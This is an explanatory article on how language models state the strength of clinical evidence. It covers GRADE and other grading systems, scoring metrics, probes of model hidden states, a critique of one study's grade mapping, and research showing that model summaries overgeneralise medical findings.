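# How Language Models Convey the Strength of Clinical Evidence, and How Their Stated Grades Differ from Internal Ones

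## What is the strength of clinical evidence, and how can a model's summary misstate it?

The strength of clinical evidence is how much confidence the available studies justify in a medical claim, such as that a drug prevents strokes. Researchers also call it the certainty or quality of evidence, and guideline panels usually grade it from high to very low. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarise medical research for clinicians and patients. Their summaries can report a finding correctly but mislead readers about how far to trust it.

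Suppose the claim "Drug X halves the risk of a second stroke within a year" rests on one trial with 80 patients. Four of the 40 who took the drug had a second stroke, compared with eight of the 40 who took a placebo, so the risk was 10% with the drug and 20% without it. With so few strokes, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that the data leave plausible, runs from about 25 fewer strokes per 100 patients to about 5 more.

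If five large trials with 20,000 patients in total then find the same 20% and 10%, the interval shrinks to between 9 and 11 fewer strokes per 100. The sentence about drug X stays the same but deserves far more weight. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), part of a series on the widely used GRADE system for grading evidence, defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range. If the threshold is "no effect", the small trial's interval includes it and the large trials' interval does not.

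The choice of threshold matters for anyone who paraphrases a result. In Guyatt and colleagues' example, pooled trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia show 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole interval lies on the side of benefit, so it gives no reason to doubt that corticosteroids reduce deaths. But it includes reductions smaller than 10 per 1,000, which leaves some doubt that they prevent at least that many. Adding the word "substantially" to a summary therefore changes the claim, and the same trials may support the new claim less well.

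The strength of clinical evidence depends on the kind of study as well as its size. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatment at random, so the groups should differ at the start only by luck. In an observational study, researchers record what happens to patients without assigning their treatment, so the patients who got the treatment may have been healthier to begin with. A systematic review uses a stated method to gather the studies on one question, and often includes a meta-analysis, which combines their results into one estimate.

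Observational studies in the 1990s linked heart bypass surgery on a beating heart ("off-pump") to better early outcomes than surgery on a stopped heart, and the method became popular again. Then one randomised trial of 2,203 patients found a 28% higher risk of death at five years in the off-pump group, while another, of 4,752 patients, found no difference in a combined count of deaths, strokes, heart attacks, kidney failure and repeat procedures. A meta-analysis of eight trials later concluded that the off-pump method increases long-term mortality. Even an accurate summary of the observational studies alone would have needed a warning that patients were not randomly assigned to the two operations.

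### Truth, evidence, advice and confidence

Readers easily confuse four properties of a medical statement: whether it is true, how strong the evidence for it is, how strongly a panel recommends acting on it, and how confident a model is in its answer.

The strength of the evidence for a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. The claim that drug X halves a risk could be true even if the only evidence is a trial of 80 people, and it could be false even after five large trials if they all shared a flaw. Medical reversals, in which a randomised trial finds that a practice already in use is no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care, show how this happens with real treatments. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched 3,017 randomised trials from the Lancet, JAMA and the New England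 Journal of Medicine. They set aside 1,373 trials of novel practices and another 1,229 in which an established practice did well or the result was inconclusive. Of the remaining 415, they dropped 19 that a systematic review contradicted, leaving 396 reversals.

That is 13% of all the trials, or about a quarter of those that tested an established practice. Neither figure estimates how much of medicine is wrong, because researchers presumably test the practices they already doubt, and journal editors choose which results to print. Some of the reversals are also uncertain. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of them and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no review. Rates also vary by field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in high-impact oncology journals between 2009 and 2018, which is 4% of the randomised trials there.

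Reversals are also an imperfect way to separate truth from strong evidence, because a reversed practice may never have had strong evidence. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines endorsed it or if its use outside trials could be documented, and neither criterion requires good evidence. For example, compression stockings were widely used to prevent blood clots in the leg, and national stroke guidelines recommended them, although few trials had tested them in patients who had just had a stroke. A later trial of about 2,500 such patients found clots in 10% of those with stockings and 10.5% of those without, and adverse events in 5% and 1%, respectively.

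A better test for claims whose evidence earned a high grade is whether the estimates hold up in later studies. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015) applied this test to 160 bodies of evidence. High-grade estimates stayed stable less often than the people who write and use systematic reviews expected. Only 17 of the 160 had that grade, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Still, a high grade is a reason to believe a claim but doesn't guarantee that it is true.

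The strength of a recommendation is a judgement about what to do. *Going from evidence to recommendations* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) defines it as how confident one can be that a treatment's desirable effects outweigh its undesirable ones. That judgement depends on the evidence, burdens, patients' values and, for whole populations, costs and feasibility. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) says panels should generally make strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate.

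In practice, strong recommendations can rest on weak evidence or none. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, examined 202 recommendations in Irish national guidelines and found that 151 were strong. Of those 151, 78 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty and another 18 on no studies, a combined 64%. Half of the Irish guidelines dealt with emergencies, where trials are scarce and waiting is dangerous, and studies of other guidelines found lower proportions.

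Such a mismatch can be justified. The World Health Organization strongly recommended the antiviral oseltamivir for avian influenza on the basis of indirect evidence from seasonal influenza, because avian influenza kills many of its victims and doctors had no effective alternative. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes these as situations in which the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Strong evidence can also lead to a weak recommendation. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* (2017) would call for one when good trials establish a small benefit precisely but informed patients disagree about whether it is worth the side effects.

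Some guidelines print the strength of the recommendation and the strength of the evidence side by side. In the Japan Society of Pain Clinicians' *Executive summary of the guideline for prescribing opioid analgesics*, "1A" marks a strong recommendation on strong evidence and "2C" a weak recommendation on weak evidence. Under the same code, oseltamivir for avian influenza would be a 1C, a strong recommendation on weak evidence. If a model summarising that recommendation changes "strongly recommended" to "strongly supported", it presents weak evidence as strong.

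Model confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Suppose a user asks what the 80-patient trial found. The model can be almost certain, and right, that the trial found half as many strokes with drug X, but the evidence that the drug works is still weak. Model confidence is easy to confuse with certainty of evidence because GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* also calls the latter "confidence in estimates". The handbook's term refers to the confidence of people assessing a body of research, not to a model's odds of being right. All four properties can differ in a single case. Drug X may in fact work although the evidence is weak, a panel may strongly recommend it because stroke is serious and the drug is cheap, and a model may be 99% sure that it has described the trial correctly.

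### Where to look for a grade

A summary conveys the strength of evidence first through its wording. "Drug X halves the risk", "drug X probably lowers the risk" and "drug X may lower the risk" make the same finding sound more or less certain, and most readers see only this expressed strength. Specialists choose these words carefully. In their guidance on imprecise results, Guyatt and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider lowering the grade by two levels instead of one if "may" describes a result better than "likely".

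Reporting the 80-patient trial as "Drug X halves the risk" is certainty inflation, because only the five large trials justify that wording. If the trial enrolled only men under 60, "Drug X protects stroke survivors" is an overgeneralisation, meaning that it covers patients the trial didn't study. A summary can also be too cautious, and "may help" understates a result from 20,000 patients. If a model writes "may" before every finding, it avoids overconfidence, but readers cannot tell the strong findings from the weak ones.

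A user can also ask the model to grade the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The answer is the model's stated grade, which is easy to check against the grade that experts gave. The stated grade can differ from what the model's wording implies, as when a model describes a treatment in confident prose but labels the evidence "low" when asked.

The third place is inside the model. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates every token's list using the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. Researchers often use the hidden state at the last token of a claim, because in most current models only that token's list can draw on every word of the claim.

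People can't read a grade directly from a hidden state's list of numbers, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from those numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the products. Suppose a hidden state held just three numbers, 2, −1 and 4, and the probe's weights were 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The sum is 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, which is above a cut-off of zero, so the probe labels the claim well supported. To find the weights, researchers take many claims with known grades and have a computer adjust the weights until the probe labels as many claims correctly as possible. They then test the probe on claims that weren't used to fit it. For four grades, the probe has a set of weights for each grade and chooses the grade with the largest sum.

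Calling the probe's output an internal grade is misleading, because the model has not judged anything and may not use the pattern that the probe detects. The pattern may not even concern evidence. If most of the well-supported claims in the training set contain the word "recommended", the probe may just be detecting that word. These doubts apply to *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), the best-known measurement of a gap between stated and internal grades.

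### How to score a grade

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and whether an accuracy of 46% is good depends on the mix of grades. Suppose that among 100 claims, 50 have low-certainty evidence, 25 moderate, 20 very low and 5 high. An accuracy of 46% is better than picking one of the four grades at random, which would score about 25%, but worse than answering "low" every time without reading the claims, which would score 50%. The score from always giving the most common label is called the majority baseline. A classifier that falls below it has not shown by its accuracy that it can grade evidence.

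AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem because it is calculated from scores instead of final labels. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a probe scores three well-supported claims 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two weakly supported claims 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a well-supported claim with a weakly supported one. The well-supported claim scores higher in all but one pair (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. A classifier that gives every claim the same score gets 50%, however common one label is. With four grades, researchers can calculate the AUROC for each grade against the other three and average the results.

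Human grades do not always do well on this scale. *Assessing the predictive validity of strength of evidence grades* measured how well experts' grades separated estimates that later held steady from those that shifted, and found an equivalent figure of only 56% to 58%. AUROC also measures only ranking, so a probe can rank every claim correctly and still mislabel many of them because its cut-off between "strong" and "weak" is in the wrong place.

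Rank correlation takes account of the order of the grades, whereas accuracy does not. If a claim has high-certainty evidence, "moderate" and "very low" count as equally wrong under accuracy, although "moderate" is much closer. Spearman's rank correlation runs from 1 (the two rankings have the same order) through 0 (no consistent relation) to −1 (the reverse order). If experts rank five claims 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by strength and a model ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the ranks differ by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

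A model's grades can have a rank correlation of 1 with the correct grades and an accuracy of 0%. Suppose the correct grades for three claims are high, moderate and low, and the model grades them moderate, low and very low. Every grade is wrong, but the claims are in the right order. A reader who knew that the model always graded one level too low could correct every grade.

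## How do grading systems rate evidence, and can their grades share one scale?

To check a model's grade, researchers need a correct grade to compare it with. In medicine, this reference grade usually comes from people who have read the studies and applied a written grading system. More than 100 organisations endorse one such system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Others are also in use, and similar-looking grades from different systems can measure different things. Researchers who collect claims from several systems therefore have to convert the grades to one scale, and a poor conversion makes some reference grades wrong.

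### GRADE, step by step

Raters begin with a question that specifies the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). For drug X, the question could be whether adults who have had a stroke are less likely to have another within a year if they take the drug instead of a placebo. Raters also list the other outcomes that patients care about, such as death and major bleeding.

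They then grade the evidence for each outcome separately, because trials that counted strokes carefully may have recorded bleeding poorly. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) and BMJ Best Practice both start randomised trials at high certainty and non-randomised studies at low. BMJ Best Practice also lists five reasons to lower the grade, each by one or two levels: risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias.

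Risk of bias is the danger that flaws in a study's design or conduct have distorted its result, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting. Raters using *Core GRADE 4* classify each study as low or high risk, then check how much weight the high-risk studies carry in the combined result and whether their results differ from the rest. If flawed trials supply 60% of the data on drug X and show a much larger benefit than the sound trials, raters have a good reason to lower the grade. Lowering it would be hard to justify if the flawed trials supplied only 5% of the data and agreed with the others.

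Evidence is imprecise when its confidence interval is too wide. Under BMJ Best Practice's test, an interval is too wide if the clinical decision would probably differ between its two ends. The 80-patient trial of drug X is very imprecise by this test, because its interval includes both a large benefit and some harm.

Inconsistency means that the studies' estimates lie far apart and their confidence intervals barely overlap. Indirectness means that the studies addressed a question related to, but different from, the one being asked. They may have enrolled younger patients than the ones who will get the treatment, tested a new operation only in a highly specialised centre, or measured blood pressure when patients care about strokes.

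Publication bias arises when studies with unwelcome results go unpublished. It is hard to judge because raters must draw conclusions about studies they can't see. *Core GRADE 4* treats a set of small, industry-funded studies as a reason to suspect it.

Raters now have to deal with too many published studies as well as missing ones. The GRADE Working Group's *Do You Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes an analysis by Spick and colleagues of papers that reuse large health datasets. Together, nine of these datasets yielded about 11,577 more papers in 2025 than the earlier trend predicted, roughly half of their total that year. Increasingly formulaic titles suggested that AI tools had helped to write many of the papers. Authors who test many associations and publish only the significant ones will produce false findings, so agreement among many studies is less reassuring than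 it used to be.

Raters can also raise a grade, though they rarely do. They may raise it if the effect is very large, which makes it more likely that there is at least some effect, or if larger doses go with larger effects (a dose-response gradient). They may also raise it if confounding works against the result. For example, if the patients who got a treatment were sicker to begin with and still did better, the true benefit is probably larger than the estimate.

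Raters assign one of four levels of certainty. High certainty means they are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and moderate certainty means they believe it is probably close. Low certainty means the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate, and very low certainty means it probably is.

Suppose the five large trials of drug X provide high-certainty evidence that it prevents strokes, but only two of them recorded major bleeding. Raters lower the grade for bleeding by one level because the interval runs from fewer bleeds to many more, and by another because the doctors who counted the bleeds knew who was taking the drug, which leaves low-certainty evidence on bleeding. The overall grade is usually the lowest grade among the outcomes that are critical to the decision. If bleeding is critical, the overall grade for drug X is low, even though the grade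 for strokes is high. Reporting "high-certainty evidence for drug X" would wrongly apply the grade for strokes to the whole treatment.

Raters normally publish the details behind their ratings in a summary of findings table. According to points from *Core GRADE 6* reproduced in a health-information forum post (HIFA's *BMJ*, 2025), these tables show the relative and absolute effects for each outcome, the certainty of the evidence, and the reasons for rating it up or down. A model that reads only a review's abstract may miss all of these details.

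A guideline panel decides how strongly to recommend a treatment only after rating the evidence. In GRADE, a strong recommendation implies that all or almost all people would choose the treatment, and a weak one (also called conditional) implies that informed people's choices would vary. GRADE Guidance 46, published in May 2026, adds environmental effects to the criteria that panels may weigh, so a recommendation can change even when the evidence on patients' health does not. The GRADE Working Group reports that the guidance reworked an earlier conditional recommendation that people continue eating red meat at their current level. Considering environmental harms would have reversed the advice to eating less, without any new trial of red meat and health.

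*Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) presents the new Core GRADE series as a response to two decades of GRADE papers that had left users with outdated, poorly organised advice. An online GRADE Book is due to replace the GRADE Handbook during 2026. Anyone who builds an answer key from GRADE ratings should therefore record when the raters worked and which guidance they used.

### Standard wording for each level

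GRADE also has standard phrases for reporting results. The table below adapts the version in *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization*, a systematic review, to a treatment that lowers a risk.

| Certainty | Important effect | Smaller effect | No important effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | reduces the risk | reduces the risk slightly | makes little to no difference |
| Moderate | probably reduces the risk | probably reduces the risk slightly | probably makes little to no difference |
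| Low | may reduce the risk | may reduce the risk slightly | may make little to no difference |
| Very low | uncertain whether it changes the risk | uncertain whether it changes the risk | uncertain whether it changes the risk |

"Probably" and "may" express certainty, while "slightly" expresses the size of the effect. A writer who shortens "probably reduces the risk slightly" to "slightly reduces the risk" keeps the size but raises the stated certainty from moderate to high. Someone comparing a model's summary with its source can easily catch such changes if the source used the standard phrases.

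Evidence that a drug has little or no effect can also be high certainty. "Makes little to no difference" is a firm claim that needs good evidence, unlike "uncertain whether it changes the risk". Either conclusion might lead a doctor not to prescribe the drug, but further trials would be much more useful in the uncertain case.

*Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of systematic reviews, used GRADE's phrases only where a review had rated the certainty of the evidence. Where a review had not, the overview reported only the statistical difference. This is a sensible precedent for leaving missing grades blank when putting different systems' grades on one scale.

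### How far human raters agree

BMJ Best Practice warns that raters can't apply GRADE mechanically and that two people "might reasonably come to different conclusions" about the same evidence. It still calls the framework reproducible, citing a 2013 study by Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues. These claims are compatible because trained raters can agree much of the time and still disagree on borderline cases, such as whether a moderately wide confidence interval justifies lowering the rating by one level. Raters record a reason for every change, so readers can see where they disagreed.

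The share of identical grades is a poor measure of agreement, because raters who favour the same grade will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each grade 60% of outcomes low and 40% moderate. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose "low" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of outcomes and "moderate" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they would match on 52%. If they actually match on 76%, they exceed chance by 24 percentage points out of a possible 48, and kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

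Agreement between human raters also limits how well a model can be expected to do. If a second trained rater would match the answer key on 76% of outcomes, a model that matches it on 75% is doing about as well as a person. The key should be checked before the remaining 25% are counted as the model's errors.

### What other systems grade

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a panel that advises on screening, counselling and preventive drugs for people without symptoms. Its letter grades combine the size of the net benefit (benefits minus harms) with how certain the panel is about it. In the grid in the USPSTF's procedure manual, when certainty is high, the grade is A for a substantial net benefit, B for moderate, C for small, and D for zero or negative. The grades are the same at moderate certainty, except that a substantial net benefit gets a B. If certainty is low, the panel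 issues an "I statement" instead of a letter from A to D, meaning that the evidence is insufficient.

All four letters can therefore rest on high-certainty evidence. USPSTF's *Section 5*, an archived chapter of the manual, says the panel is careful to keep certainty separate from the size of the benefit. The letter alone doesn't show the two separately, although the text of each recommendation usually does.

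USPSTF certainty also differs from GRADE certainty. USPSTF's *Grade Definitions* defines certainty as the likelihood that the panel's assessment of net benefit is correct. This assessment covers the balance of all benefits and harms, whereas a GRADE rating starts with one outcome. The USPSTF uses three levels of certainty, while GRADE uses four. The USPSTF also leaves financial costs out of the balance, but GRADE panels may weigh them.

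The meaning of the letters has also changed. For a C, the USPSTF made no recommendation for or against routine use in 1998, recommended against routine use in 2007, and since 2012 has recommended offering the service selectively. The panel says a C has essentially meant the same thing throughout: a small net benefit and a close balance of benefits and harms. Before May 2007, a C also required "at least fair" evidence that the service could improve health. A C did not simply mean weak evidence in any of these versions.

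The Community Preventive Services Task Force (CPSTF) judges programmes for whole communities, such as teaching schoolchildren to manage their asthma. It recommends a programme, recommends against it or finds the evidence insufficient. It also labels the evidence for many of its recommendations "strong" or "sufficient".

The levels of evidence from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine mainly rank study designs. For questions about treatment, a systematic review of randomised trials is normally level 1, a single randomised trial level 2, and reasoning from biological mechanisms level 5. Users can adjust a study's level, for instance lowering it if the study was badly run or raising it if the study found a very large effect. The levels help busy clinicians decide what to read first, but two level 1 reviews can leave very different amounts of doubt.

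Guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association give each recommendation two codes. The class of recommendation gives the strength of the advice, from class 1 (strongly recommended) through 2a and 2b to class 3 (no benefit, or harm). The level of evidence runs from A (high-quality evidence from more than one randomised trial) to C (limited data or expert opinion). A translation of these guidelines to an evidence scale should use only the level.

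Trialstreamer is an automatically compiled database of randomised trial reports. For each trial, its software estimates the probability that the risk of bias is low. Trialstreamer is not a grading system, but the table includes it because Tayebi Arasteh turned that probability into an evidence grade.

| System | What receives the grade | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE certainty | A body of evidence, one outcome at a time | High, moderate, low, very low |
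| GRADE strength | A recommendation | Strong, weak |
| USPSTF letter | A recommendation (I means that the panel could not make one) | A, B, C, D, I |
| USPSTF certainty | A body of evidence on net benefit | High, moderate, low |
| CPSTF finding | A recommendation, often with a label for the body of evidence | Recommended, recommended against, insufficient |
| Oxford levels | Mainly a single study or review, by design | 1 to 5 |
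| American cardiology class | A recommendation | 1, 2a, 2b, 3 |
| American cardiology level | The body of evidence behind a recommendation | A, B, C, with subdivisions |
| Trialstreamer score | A single trial's risk of bias | Probability from 0 to 1 |

### Testing one four-level mapping

Tayebi Arasteh's experiment needed thousands of claims with known grades, so it combined several sources under GRADE's four labels. The table gives the mapping, with the number of claims in brackets. The last column holds the medical reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues catalogued.

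| Harmonised grade | USPSTF | CPSTF | Trialstreamer | Medical reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A (12) | For or against, on strong evidence (106) | None | Apparent grade before the reversal (395) |
| Moderate | B (35) | For, on sufficient evidence or with no strength stated; against, with no strength stated (68) | Top quarter of scores (4,970) | None |
| Low | C (7) | Insufficient evidence (50) | Middle half of scores (9,945) | None |
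| Very low | D (19) and I (49) | None | Bottom quarter of scores (4,955) | None |

The USPSTF column conflicts with the USPSTF's own definitions. Grade A matches high certainty. Grade B can mean high or moderate certainty, so "moderate" is right for some of the 35 claims but may be too low for others. Grade C requires at least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small, and D requires at least moderate certainty that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. Only the I statement means that certainty is low. The column labels C "low" and D "very low", so all 26 claims with those grades have labels that the definitions rule out.

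The mapping converts a USPSTF grade of D to very low, even when the panel is more certain than that. In *Genital Herpes Infection* (2023), the panel gave a D to routine blood tests for people without symptoms, recommending against them because it concluded "with moderate certainty" that the harms outweigh the benefits. Its earlier review had covered 17 studies with 9,736 participants, and an update found nothing new. The common tests perform poorly in a population where most people are uninfected, and the panel estimated that nearly one in two positive diagnoses in general practice could be false. There is no cure, and the role of antiviral drugs in people without symptoms is unclear.

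That label can be defended. Tayebi Arasteh built each USPSTF claim from the topic and the type of service, so the herpes claim is a heading with no assertion, "Screening for genital herpes infection". If it is read as "this screening does people good", its support is poor, because the evidence is against it. The harmonised scale then measures how well the evidence supports a favourable claim, and D belongs at the bottom.

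But the mapping doesn't follow that reading elsewhere. The CPSTF recommended against policies that make it easier to transfer young offenders to the adult justice system. Tayebi Arasteh turned this into the claim that such policies are an effective way to prevent violence, marked it as false, and graded it moderate. So favourable claims that panels had rejected received "moderate" in one column and "very low" in the other. Herpes screening should be moderate if the scale measures certainty about the panel's conclusion, and the transfer policy shouldn't be if it measures support for the favourable claim.

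Rating both D and I as "very low" also hides a difference that matters in a clinic. The USPSTF tells clinicians to discourage a service graded D, but for a service graded I, it tells them that patients offered the service should understand the uncertainty. A reader who sees only "very low" can't tell whether researchers have found the service unhelpful or don't yet know.

USPSTF's *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022) shows the error with C most clearly. The panel considered cholesterol-lowering statins for adults aged 40 to 75 who had at least one risk factor, such as high blood pressure, but no history of cardiovascular disease. It gave statin use a B for people whose estimated ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event was 10% or more, and a C for those whose risk was between 7.5% and 10%. It had moderate certainty in both conclusions and based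 them on the same review of 22 trials.

The difference is how much a patient stands to gain. Across 15 trials, statins lowered the relative risk of a combined set of cardiovascular events by 28%, and the relative benefit appeared similar across the groups the review compared. If that reduction held for ten years, 100 people with a 12% risk would have about 3.4 fewer events, and 100 people with an 8% risk would have about 2.2 fewer. The mapping rates the larger benefit "moderate" and the smaller one "low", although the panel was equally certain about both. GRADE's standard wording would add "slightly" for the smaller benefit, but the mapping changes "probably" to "may" instead.

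The statin claim graded low, as printed in the paper, includes the age range and the risk factors but not the ten-year risk. The wording may be shortened, but it fits both the B group and the C group, so even a perfect grader couldn't know which label to give.

The mapping would split other services in the same way. The Congressional Research Service report *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* lists colorectal cancer screening as an A at ages 50 to 75, a B at 45 to 49 and a C above 75. The mapping would turn these grades into high, moderate and low. Some of that difference could reflect thinner evidence on younger and older people, and some could reflect a smaller benefit, but a reader can't tell from the letters how much each contributes.

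Both task forces use the phrase "insufficient evidence", but the CPSTF's 50 insufficient findings were translated as low and the USPSTF's 49 I statements as very low. Either choice might be defensible, because neither panel divides weak evidence into GRADE's two lower levels, but using both is not. A model that graded all 99 claims "low" would be marked wrong on 49 of them because of the inconsistent translation, not because of the evidence.

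These errors affect few claims, because the USPSTF supplied only 122 of the 20,611 that were graded. Trialstreamer supplied 19,870, or 96%, so its labels matter most. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by their estimated probability of a low risk of bias, then graded the top quarter moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low.

That procedure fixes the mix of grades in advance, so a quarter of the trials in the database would be rated very low and a quarter moderate even if all of them were excellent or all were poor. A trial's grade can also change just because other trials are added to the database. The paper accurately describes the result as a relative quality tier, whereas GRADE's labels are meant to indicate how far to trust an estimate.

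Tayebi Arasteh chose quarters because most trials score as having a low risk of bias, and a fixed cut-off would have put almost all of them in one grade. He also ran a sensitivity analysis with a fixed cut-off, which makes a trial's grade independent of how other trials score. With either method, the score is a machine's estimate of a single trial's risk of bias. Such estimates can be useful, but risk of bias is only one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty. The score doesn't account for wide confidence intervals, conflicting trials, unsuitable patients or missing studies. The 80-patient trial of drug X and a trial of 4,000 patients could get the same score if both teams worked equally carefully.

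The reversals make up 395 of the 513 claims graded high, or 77%. Tayebi Arasteh gave them the grade they apparently had before a trial overturned them, and set it to high unless the catalogue indicated otherwise. But doctors can adopt a practice widely without strong evidence, as they did with compression stockings for stroke patients. So for most of the claims graded high, the grade is an assumption about what doctors once believed rather than a panel's judgment after reading the studies.

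The text of these claims can also contradict the label. According to Tayebi Arasteh, each reversal states the belief that doctors held beforehand. But one claim, about locked pesticide storage boxes meant to prevent self-poisoning in rural Sri Lanka, describes the later trial of more than 53,000 households, reports that the boxes didn't reduce poisonings, and calls the result a reversal. It is labeled "high" and "false". A careful reader would say that the text is probably true, and that the large trial it describes supports the opposite of the belief the label refers to.

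Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that the mapping involves judgement and that keeping each framework's own grades would be a stronger design. A model that applied GRADE correctly would disagree with many of these labels, though how this affects the measured gap between stated and internal grades depends on the rest of the experiment.

### What a defensible mapping would need

Every item would need to be a full claim, with a population, a comparison, an outcome and a direction. For example, "Screening for genital herpes infection" would become "Routine blood tests for genital herpes do more harm than good in people without symptoms". A rater can grade that claim, and the USPSTF rates the evidence for it as moderate. Including the direction also lets raters give strong evidence of no benefit a different label from no evidence.

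The grade should come from a judgement of certainty, never from the strength of a recommendation. This is often easy for the USPSTF, which states the certainty in many of its recommendations. Both statin groups would be graded moderate. The size of the benefit and the panel's advice could go in separate columns.

The systems also have different numbers of levels, and a translator shouldn't make a grade more precise than the original supports. An I statement could map to "low or very low", and a scorer could accept either. A B grade whose text doesn't state the certainty could map to "moderate or high". A translator should treat "insufficient evidence" the same way whichever panel wrote it. Claims that no panel has graded, including single trials and most reversals, should stay ungraded, though a trial could still be listed with a machine-generated risk-of-bias score, labeled as such.

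The mapping would then need to be tested. Two trained raters could apply GRADE to a few hundred of the claims without seeing the original grades. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, would show how clear the task is, and their agreement with the mapped grades would show whether the mapping works. Researchers could also report results separately for each grading system. If a model does well on CPSTF claims and badly on USPSTF claims, the mapping may be at fault.

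Even then, the shared scale would be rough. A USPSTF judgement about net benefit is closest to GRADE's overall grade for all the critical outcomes, but the two panels could still reach different verdicts on the same studies. The sources can probably support at most three levels, with low and very low combined. The stricter rules would also exclude Trialstreamer and the reversals, leaving at most 346 of the 20,611 graded claims, or less than 2%. A study of useful size would need claims from another source, most obviously the summary of findings tables in systematic reviews, where raters have already graded each outcome and explained why.

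## Do models' summaries and answers keep the strength of the evidence they report?

Researchers can check how firmly a model states a finding by comparing its summary with the original study, or its answer with the guideline it paraphrases. They don't need to agree on a grading scale first. Most of these comparisons have found that models make findings sound broader or firmer than their sources do. But the figures vary widely between models and requests, and depend on what the researchers count as an error.

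### Summaries of single studies

The largest test is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), which compares 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 are of abstracts from leading medical and science journals, and 600 are of full medical articles.

The coders called a conclusion "generalised" if it took any of three forms. The table shows how each form would restate an invented trial finding: "Of the 40 patients who took drug X, 36 had no second stroke within a year, compared with 32 of the 40 who took a placebo."

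| Form | Rewritten finding | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | "Drug X protects stroke patients" | The claim now covers a whole category of people |
| Present tense | "90% of patients who take drug X have no second stroke within a year" | A record of 40 people becomes a claim about patients today |
| Action-guiding | "Stroke patients should take drug X" | A result becomes advice |

A summary counted as overgeneralised if it contained one of these forms and its source contained none. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The next table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one under each of three prompts: a simple request for a summary, an instruction to work step by step, and an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

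| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
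| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The paper's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Those figures come from subtracting the 20 generalised originals from the counts above, which gives 26 for DeepSeek (46 − 20) and 73 for Llama 3.3 (93 − 20).

The score mostly measures tense. A generic claim is in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. In the paper's breakdown of the four older models' errors by type, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense for every model and prompt. A model can therefore fail by changing "reduced" to "reduces".

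The score counts each of these changes as one overgeneralisation, although some would mislead few readers and others are serious. In one abstract, weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated with" but kept the population and the comparison. In another, a procedure to restore blood flow "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients at risk of losing a limb who had no other surgical option. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option" with "significant benefits" for saving limbs.

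It can also penalise wording that guideline experts recommend. GRADE's standard phrase for high-certainty evidence, "reduces the risk", is generic and in the present tense. *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness* quotes guidance for Cochrane's lay summaries that also uses the generic present tense for a large, well-supported effect. GRADE's phrases describe a whole body of evidence, though, so the past tense is usually safer for a single trial. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad claims are sometimes justified, but they used the source as the standard because a user who asks for a summary wants the source's own conclusions. Their results show that models often broaden a conclusion, but not how often the broader conclusion lacked support.

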